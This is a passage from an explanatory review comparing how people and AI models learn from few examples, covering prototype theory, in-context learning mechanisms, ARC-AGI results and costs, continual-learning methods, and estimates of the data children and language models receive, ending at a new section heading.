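Here O is the overlap for the picture's own category and O′ the overlap for the other. The predicted error is the share of a bell curve more than SNR standard deviations above its mean. For two equally varied categories (B = 0) with S = 0.5, D = 25 and both overlaps at 0.01, the SNR with one example of each is 0.25 / √0.06, or 1.02, and the error is about 15%. With five examples of each, the SNR rises to 1.77 and the error falls to about 4%. With unlimited examples, the error is still 0.6%, because even a perfect average contains no information about how a category varies.

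If D doubles to 50, the error with one example falls from 15% to 11%. A category is easier to learn when its members differ in more ways because the distance between two points adds up differences in many directions. If there are only a few directions, one unusual feature can put a picture much closer to the wrong example, whereas the effects of unusual features tend to cancel out when there are many.

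The bias can be large. When choosing between two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the network correctly recognised 87% of the prairie gentian pictures but only 44% of the plumbago pictures, which is worse than guessing. Sorscher and colleagues don't know whether people make the same lopsided errors. They suggest that people might avoid them by assuming that a new category varies about as much as familiar ones do.

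The theory's predictions closely matched the network's errors and also fitted recordings from monkeys' brains. The researchers used the activity of 168 neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in response to pictures from 64 artificial categories. From this activity, they calculated that one more neuron could have learned to tell the categories apart with 84% accuracy from five examples, by comparison with prototypes. The monkeys themselves did not learn the categories from five pictures. The same method was 80% accurate with features from AlexNet, an older network, and 93% accurate with those from a newer one.

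A network that matches people's scores may still represent images with a different geometry. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the theory to brain scans of people looking at pictures. Some areas of the visual cortex allow more accurate few-shot sorting than others, and the distance between the centres of the clouds accounted for these differences. In artificial networks, the number of dimensions accounted for the differences in accuracy across most layers.

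A network can recognise a new category from its name about as well as from one picture. Sorscher and colleagues took word representations from a program that had learned which English words tend to occur together. They found that a simple rotation, shift and change of scale placed these representations close to the matching pictures in the network's feature space. They fitted this transformation on the 1,000 familiar categories, then used it to turn the names of new categories into prototypes. Accuracy with no pictures was 93.4%, slightly higher than with one picture. A "zero-shot" score like this relies on all the text containing words such as "coati" that the program learned from.

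### People and simple learning rules on new objects

For a direct comparison, people and networks have to learn the same new objects from the same pictures. Lee and DiCarlo's *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* includes such an experiment, in which 70 people learned to tell apart 64 pairs of computer-generated objects. On each trial, a person saw a picture of one of two objects for a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys, and found out whether the choice was right. No picture appeared twice, and the object's position, size, angle and background kept changing.

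People had to guess on the first trial. They were right 65% of the time on the second trial and 75% after four examples. By the hundredth trial they had reached 87%, so they learned fast at first, but many pairs remained difficult.

Lee and DiCarlo then gave the same task to 2,408 computer models. Each model used features from one layer of a network pretrained on photographs, and these features never changed. A simple rule adjusted only the last step, from features to choice. The model calculated a score for each key by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results, and it chose the key with the higher score. After feedback, the rule changed the weights as follows:

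new weights = old weights + β × features of the picture

The number β depended on the feedback and could be positive or negative. If a choice was right, for example, the rule could strengthen the link between the key pressed and the features in the picture.

Over all 100 trials, the best model was right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for the average person. Five of the 22 people who completed all 64 pairs did better overall than the best model, averaging 92%. All 2,408 models were less accurate than people over the first five trials, but many had caught up or moved ahead by the last few. The best models also tended to be less accurate on the same pairs as people were.

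In the researchers' one-shot experiment, people also generalised better than the best models when the new picture was blurred or noisy, had pixels missing, or showed the object at a different size. People were almost perfect when only the position, background or contrast changed, or when the object turned within the plane of the picture.

The models' slow start could come from their features or from their way of learning. The choice of features accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched people, and the choice among seven learning rules for less than 0.1%. Lee and DiCarlo conclude that better features are the more promising way to close the gap. But all seven rules changed the weights in the same basic way, so the experiment provides little evidence about very different ways of learning. People might, for example, build a mental model of an object's shape from one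 view, somewhat as BPL infers the strokes of a character.

The experiment may also understate people's lead. A fifth of a second is too short for people to move their eyes to a useful part of the picture, and some of the people recruited online may not have paid attention throughout.

The assumption that features stay fixed is probably reasonable for a task lasting a few minutes, but less so for longer training. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) found that training macaques on objects changes the inferior temporal cortex itself.

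### What models trained on images and text still get wrong

The networks in these experiments learned from photographs with category labels. Many newer models learn from images paired with text, so that a picture and its description end up close together in one feature space. Such a model can classify a picture by finding the category name nearest to it. If a name is rare or ambiguous, the model may put it in the wrong place in that space, even when it separates pictures of different categories well.

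*Seeing Before Naming* (Adineera and Kim, 2026) presents SynerNet, which starts from a pretrained image-and-text model and uses a few labelled pictures to learn a corrected representation of each category's name. The table shows its accuracy on four collections.

| Collection | 1 example per category | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 72.7% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| Flowers | 66.1% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
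| Textures | 49.3% | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Insects and spiders | 33.8% | 41.2% | 45.4% |

The model can recognise most landmarks from four pictures, but 16 are too few for most insects and spiders, whose categories may differ only in small details. Adineera and Kim did not test people on these pictures, so the low score for insects doesn't show that the model does worse than people. The categories also may not be new to the model. Adineera and Kim call them "novel" because the model has to learn them in the test, but they did not check whether the categories appeared in the pretraining data.

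General-purpose AI models, which answer questions about images and text, have become very good at tasks that most people find easy, but they still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions about images and text. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

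The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got the original version wrong, so the test contains few things that models had already mastered. But other researchers found a similar pattern in a different set of questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces; 41% to failures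 to infer something the picture doesn't show, such as what had happened earlier; and only 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason, which suggests a shared weakness more than random slips.

These tests help explain some failures at few-shot learning, though they don't measure it, since counting mugs doesn't require learning a new pattern. A learner that misses the small hook on a character can't use the hook to recognise the character again, however good its method of learning from one example. Similarly, in a visual rule puzzle, a model may work out the right rule but still give a wrong answer because it has miscounted the squares.

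## What can current models learn from examples in a prompt?

Current language models can learn a notation, the rules of a game or part of a language from material in a prompt. The best models now match or beat typical people on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Models lose what they learn this way once the prompt is gone, unless someone stores it elsewhere.

### Two lines of an invented notation

Suppose a prompt consists of these three lines, the last one unfinished:

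```
tam3 → tam tam tam
lor2 → lor lor
vek4 →
```

A language model continues the text in four steps.

1. It splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. In each layer of the network, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions. It gives more weight to positions whose numbers match what the current position is looking for. The last arrow can collect information about what stood before and after the other two arrows. Researchers call a network built from such layers a transformer.
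3. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it has picked up the rule, "vek" gets the highest.
4. The model adds "vek" to the text and starts again. It has to write the word four times and then end the line.

The model's parameters don't change while it processes the prompt. But it already learned during pretraining what digits mean and that an arrow often separates a question from its answer. Two examples are enough because they only have to identify one of the many rules the model can already represent.

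*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this way of learning famous. It introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task on thousands of examples. OpenAI instead put the examples in GPT-3's prompt, usually between 10 and 100 of them. With only an instruction, GPT-3 got 34.2% of three-digit additions right. Its accuracy rose to 65.5% with one example and 80.4% with a prompt full of examples.

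On trivia questions the gain was smaller, from 64.3% to 71.2%. Examples of other trivia questions can't have taught GPT-3 the missing facts, so they probably showed it what kind of answer to give. Examples in a prompt can therefore teach a model something new or help it use what it learned in training, and the score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Three accounts of how it works

Models can copy sequences from earlier in a prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple mechanism for this. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "Zarnov" followed "Professor" once, the head makes "Zarnov" more likely after the next "Professor". These heads form during a short period of training, when models also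 suddenly get better at using earlier text. The paper shows that the heads cause much of this ability in small models, but its evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

Exact copying would fail on the invented notation. The last arrow was followed by "lor", so the head would predict "lor" again. The network needs a looser rule, such as "repeat the word that began this line". Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found other heads that seem to carry a compact description of the whole task (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*). Disabling these heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of them had been induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step toward something more abstract.

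**Implicit gradient descent.** Gradient descent is the technical name for a network's ordinary step-by-step training. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that attention can produce the same result as such a step without changing any parameter. Take the rule y = wx with unknown w, and start from w = 0. One step of size η on the squared error over the examples gives

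w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

so the prediction for a new item x̂ is

ŷ = η Σ (xᵢx̂) yᵢ

The second formula adds up the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its xᵢ matches the new item. A simplified attention layer does exactly this. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), a step size of 0.2 and a new item of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (3 × 3 + 6 × 6) = 9, which matches the rule y = 3x. When the researchers trained small transformers on such problems, the models learned nearly the same solution.

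It is much less clear whether large language models do this with ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model (*Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*) and found that the two changed its predictions differently. The order of the examples in a prompt also affects a language model's answer, but it makes no difference to a gradient step taken over all the examples at once.

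**Approximate Bayesian inference.** Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed that pretraining gives a model a stock of possible tasks, and that the prompt tells it which one it is facing. In symbols,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model considers possible. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found support for this idea in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 models hardly fell. The examples seem to have helped mostly by showing the kind of input and the set of possible labels.

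Wei and colleagues (2023) complicated this finding by swapping the labels, so that "positive" meant negative. Small models kept answering from what they had learned in training, but large ones followed the swapped labels. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a mathematical condition that any exact Bayesian learner meets when the order of examples doesn't matter, and language models often violated it. If the models are doing Bayesian inference, it is therefore only a rough approximation.

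The three accounts can be compatible. Bayesian inference describes what a good learner should conclude from the examples, while copying and gradient descent describe how a network might reach that conclusion. Researchers still disagree about how far results from small models on artificial problems apply to large models.

### What kind of practice produces this ability

A learner can answer a question from the examples in front of it or from memory of earlier training. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) tested when people and transformers do each. They trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same task, seeing a sequence of items and answering a query about it. Some learners trained on sequences that kept recurring, and others on sequences that were nearly always new.

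Repetition led both people and transformers to memorise answers, while variety led them to learn the rule and apply it to new items. A balanced mixture let them do both. People did better when the varied sequences came early, but transformers did not.

The experiment weakens the claim that learning from context is unique to one kind of learner. Training shaped the strategies of people and transformers in similar ways, but the similarity doesn't extend to how much training each needs, because the people started with a lifetime of experience and the transformers with none.

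Variety in training can also teach neural networks to combine newly learned words in new ways, which critics had long thought they couldn't do. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "dax backwards". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many tiny invented languages, in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as "repeat three times". The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could only succeed by working out each word from a few examples and recombining it.

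Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples from such a language and asked them to interpret ten new phrases. The people were right 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The network also made similar kinds of mistakes, though they had included human-like mistakes in its training. It was limited to the kind of recombination it had practised. On another test, it failed every item that required a longer answer than those in its training.

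### A language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and there is almost no Kalamang text online. A model that translates it must therefore have learned nearly everything from the prompt. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) chose Kalamang for this reason in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They gave models a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct translation.

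| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, the best model tested | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

The models may not have learned by following the grammar book's explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the example sentences. Both Kalamang results also rest on a single human learner and on models that are now several generations old.

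### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around a definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. A program that plays excellent chess after millions of games is highly skilled, but by this definition the number of games it needed counts against its intelligence.

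To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the puzzles rely only on things nearly everyone knows, such as the fact that objects persist and can bump into each other. They avoid words and cultural symbols. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style but much smaller. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 is the background, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 3 |
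| Pair 2 | 4 0 1 / 6 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 / 6 0 1 |
| Test | 5 0 0 / 0 8 0 / 5 0 0 | ? |

The first pair fits the rule "copy every coloured cell into the bottom row". The second pair doesn't, because the 4 ends up on top of the 6. Most people would conclude that the cells fall until something stops them, and answer 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 5 8 0. But both pairs also fit a rule in which each column slides down as one piece, keeping its gaps, which would leave the upper 5 where it is. The falling rule seems more natural because people know how loose objects behave, so even here the answer depends on a prior.

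Reported human scores on ARC measure different things. On version 1, the average person solved 60.2% of the puzzles and the best person solved 98%, according to the comparison figures in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025). For version 2, the designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle could be solved. For version 3, ten people tried each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* includes only games that at least two of them finished. The frequent statement that "humans score 100%" therefore means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, and a single person picked at random would score lower.

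In version 3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h the number that a typical successful first-time player took. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. There is a cap on the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more.

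### Scores and costs in late 2026

Models took years to make progress on version 1, where the best scores stayed below 20% until 2024 (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). They took about six months on version 3. Every leading model scored below 1% when version 3 came out in March 2026, but Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. The table combines the scores that ARC Prize lists up to 20 November 2026 with scores under its standard set-up from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

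| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, best listed | Version 3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |

The last two models do well on the static puzzles but very badly on the games, so inferring a rule from given examples is a different skill from acting to find out what to look at.

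The gap between the last two columns comes largely from memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the older parts of a long game. OpenAI first drew attention to this difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action and 38.3% when the software kept it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person who forgot her train of thought after each key press would also do badly, so the higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people.

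The number of actions matters most for sample efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the designers expected that models might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. They now find that once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. In these games, the best models learn from less experience than a typical person, though the action count doesn't include how much they compute between actions.

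That computing is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers received about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished. In the standard set-up, the run with the most reasoning scored best and cost the least, at $26,098. Small specialised systems are far cheaper. The winner of the 2025 contest on version 2 solved 24% of the puzzles for about $0.20 each (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)). In the 2026 contest, whose entries also have to run without internet access, the best score rose to 91.25%.

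### Is ARC mostly a test of vision?

People see an ARC puzzle as a picture, while language models have usually received it as rows of numbers. Hu and colleagues argue that this difference causes much of the models' difficulty with the puzzles. Ideas such as reflection, symmetry and gravity are visual, and people know them from looking at the world.

To test the argument, the researchers trained a network with only 18 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone, with no text. It treated each grid as an image on a larger canvas. They also built in assumptions about vision, such as that a shape remains the same when it moves or grows, which raised the network's accuracy on version 1 from 26.8% to 54.5%. A combination of several networks reached 60.4%, about the same as the average person. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters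 that scored higher and also preserves the two-dimensional layout.

A network's built-in assumptions strongly affect what it can learn from examples. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li and Xu (2024) trained an ordinary image network on a million examples of each puzzle, and it still failed on most of the puzzles. It improved a great deal after they changed how it represents positions and objects.

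These small networks don't learn from a prompt, however. The one by Hu and colleagues first trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids. For each new puzzle, it then trained for another 70 seconds on the two to four pairs given, along with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies. Without the earlier training, it solved 26.4%. Its success shows that a good visual prior can replace internet text on version 1. But on version 2 it solved only 8.3%, and the combination of several networks solved only 11.1%, so a good visual prior is not enough for puzzles that combine several rules.

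The evidence conflicts on how much perception limits systems in the games of version 3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) holds that performance depends more on perception than on planning. But the ARC Prize Foundation cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that outside researchers had built around it. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the game well enough without the software. However, the software let the model examine the grids with code, which may have made up for poor perception.

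### Have the models practised?

The puzzles are meant to be new to whoever takes the test, and the designers keep the scoring puzzles secret so that a model can't have memorised the answers. But a model can have practised on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a company can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few scoring puzzles would be very different from everything in the training data.

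The foundation believes that this has happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its best evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much it was trained on ARC tasks or how much that training helped.

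For version 3, the designers deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones. But the format has been public since 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some signs that Opus 5 had practiced on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on version 3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, but his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

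High scores would still be evidence of learning if the models had practiced on many similar games, because a model has to work out the rules of each new game, and the best models do so in few actions. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. But if companies generated practice games for this purpose, the scores are weaker evidence of learning in unfamiliar fields, where nobody has prepared the practice. The stricter standard that Chollet proposed in 2019 also requires a task to be new to the system's developer, and version 3 no longer is. According to Faisal, the next version, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require inventing new ideas.

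### What happens when the context ends

A person who has played one of these games can play it better next week, but a model that learned it in context has to learn it again in a new conversation.

The simplest remedy is to save text and put it back into a later prompt. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper prize in the 2026 contest with a version in which the model can search a complete record of what it has seen and done. Saved text works well for facts and plans but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The model also has to find and reread the right notes each time.

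Other researchers have tried to compress the context. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) proposed *Cartridges*, small blocks of numbers that replace a long document in the model's working memory. The model writes practice conversations about the document, and an algorithm adjusts the block until the model answers as it would with the whole document in its context. The blocks matched ordinary in-context learning while using about 1/39 of the memory. They also let a model with a 128,000-token context window use 484,000 tokens of the Kalamang materials.

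The model can also change its own parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then fine-tuned it on them. Without seeing the text again, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after it had also learned to write more useful notes through reinforcement learning. But as it studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, a common problem in neural networks known as catastrophic forgetting.

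Two newer methods reduce this loss. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning as the teacher. The model is trained, without an example in its prompt, to match the responses of a copy that has one. The trained model forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning and could learn several skills in a row.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots that a new fact used most (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*). The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, but by 11% with this method, which taught the new facts equally well. An 11% loss is still large for a system that would have to keep learning for years, and these experiments were too short to show whether such losses would level off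 or add up.

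## How much data do people and models learn from in total?

A leading language model learns from at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads by adulthood. The ratio falls to a few hundred if we also count people's sensory input, and by some measures people have had more data than the models. Some researchers avoid having to choose a measure by training networks on roughly the data that a child or a newly hatched chick receives.

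### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this comes to 32,000 words a day and about 210 million by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. The difference between words and tokens is small compared with the other uncertainties.

A small child probably hears fewer than two thousand words per waking hour. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon cite evidence that children process grammar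 much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 5 | about 50 million | Research cited by Bazin and colleagues |
| Child acquiring language | under 100 million | Warstadt and colleagues |
| Adult at 18 | about 200 million | Patel's 2,000 words an hour |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | Published size of the training text |
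| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | Published size of the training text |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | Published size of the training text |
| Leading models in 2026 | tens to hundreds of trillions | Patel's estimate |

The three named models were trained on between 74,000 and 200,000 times as many tokens as the adult Patel describes. Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold, which would require a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. Warstadt and colleagues give a much smaller ratio, between 1,000 and 10,000, but training sets have grown since the first BabyLM competition in 2023.

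A person's 200 million words are enough to learn one or two languages and perhaps one profession, while a leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming. A model that knew only as much as one educated adult might need far less text, but it is hard to say how much less.

### Counting what people see

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, estimated the visual part in slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He assumed that each of the two million nerve fibres connecting the eyes to the brain carries 10 bytes a second, and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years. That comes to about 57 times as much data as a training text of 10 trillion tokens.

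LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements of guinea-pig retinas, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. This is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second eye may add only about a fifth more data. The table compares LeCun's calculation with a corrected one that runs to age 12 and uses a more recent training text.

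| | LeCun, to age 4 | Corrected, to age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second, both eyes | 160 million | 12 million |
| Seconds awake | 58 million | 200 million |
| Visual data | 1,150 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Training text | 20 terabytes (10 trillion tokens) | 80 terabytes (40 trillion tokens) |
| Visual data divided by text | 57 | about 4 |

Because much of any text is predictable, each token may carry only about 4 bits of information, though it takes 16 bits to store. If so, the corrected ratio rises from 4 to 15. Hearing, touch and the sense of movement might double that figure. By this count, a 12-year-old has received more data than a language model.

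The essayist Gwern rejects this kind of comparison in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), because nearly everything that reaches the senses repeats what came just before. Someone looking at a screen receives millions of bits a second and learns almost nothing from most of them. Gwern points out that image models need only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens to represent a picture, and that small models can learn to predict those tokens. The objection especially weakens the ratio of 15, which removes the predictable part of the text but leaves most of the repetition in the visual data.

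Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses by adulthood. Assuming one new picture per waking second, at about 260 tokens each, gives roughly 100 billion tokens by age 18. By this count, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has had 400 times as much data as the person. However, the retinal estimate of 12 million bits a second corresponds to about 3 million tokens of text a second, which is more than 10,000 times the 260 tokens a second assumed here.

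Neither count includes all the data that models learn from. Many leading models also train on images, and Steven Byrnes has argued that anyone who counts what people see should count those images too.

### What blindness and deafness can show

Vision supplies nearly all the raw data that reaches the brain, more than 99% by Byrnes's rough recollection. He observes that people who have been blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except on tasks that directly require the missing sense. If the volume of sensory data explained why people need so few words, losing most of it should greatly reduce a person's general intelligence. Patel and Gwern make the same argument.

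This is good evidence that raw bits are a poor measure of useful experience, but weaker evidence that the senses hardly matter. A blind child can still learn about solid objects and distances by handling things, moving through rooms and hearing where sounds come from. Her ability to manage without sight also doesn't show that sighted children learn little from it. The comparison is clean only for people who lost a sense at birth or soon after, because someone who went blind at ten had already had ten years of visual experience.

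Patel also writes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still develop full general intelligence. But signed conversation is language too, and a deaf child in a family that signs fluently may receive a great deal of it. Gwern describes a more mixed outcome, in which deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

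### Language models with a child's supply of words

Another approach is to train a network on as much language as a child receives and test what it learns. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition described by Warstadt and colleagues, researchers train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The training text includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

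The most common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate are asleep" and "The dogs near the gate is asleep". A model answers correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues compared results from several years of research.

| Learner | Training words | Correct |
|---|---|---|
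| GPT-2, an ordinary language model design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the best design | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | close to 90% |
| 20 people's combined judgements | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT is trained to fill in hidden words as well as to predict the next one. After training on about as many words as a child hears by the early teens, it comes close to a typical person on grammar of this kind. Training on far more data may add little to the score. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of the small models were comparable on BLiMP to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens.

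Rarer constructions are much harder for the small models. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. Children learn to do this even though they rarely hear such questions. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly do better than chance at forming questions, whatever kind of text they learned from. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models do worse than people on tests of understanding what a text implies, and much worse than children at judging whether a reply is helpful and relevant.

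The organisers of the challenge are more positive about the results. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale data set, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown a learner without built-in knowledge of grammar matching a child on a child's data. Both conclusions are consistent with the results, because Wilcox's is about common grammatical patterns and Bazin and colleagues' depends mostly on rare ones.

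The small models also lack the in-context learning ability that makes large ones good at few-shot learning. The organisers looked into replacing the tests that require fine-tuning with prompts that contain no examples, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning to develop. They cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads, the parts of a network that copy earlier patterns, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times as many words as Patel's adult has encountered. With current methods, then, a model needs far more data than a person before it can learn a new pattern from a few examples, at least if one counts only words.

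Progress has been slow since 2024. In the 100-million-word category of the 2025 competition, no new entry beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, on the overall score. Adding pictures has not helped either. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) say they dropped the separate category for text with images partly because no entry had outperformed the organisers' own simple models.

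The limit of 100 million words also makes the comparison look more equal than it is. Models are allowed to go through their text about ten times, which brings the total to as many as a billion words. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers answer that people can return to what they remember, and Gwern notes that children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Outside help can matter more than repetition. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes the model that ranked first, when submitted, in the new category for English, Dutch and Chinese. Its developers had a large pretrained model summarise and translate the training text, so Qwenfant benefited indirectly from the far larger amount of text that model was trained on.

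GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. If the models learned as children do, the conversations should have helped them more. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models probably learn from different aspects of their input, such as who is speaking.

### Learning through a child's camera

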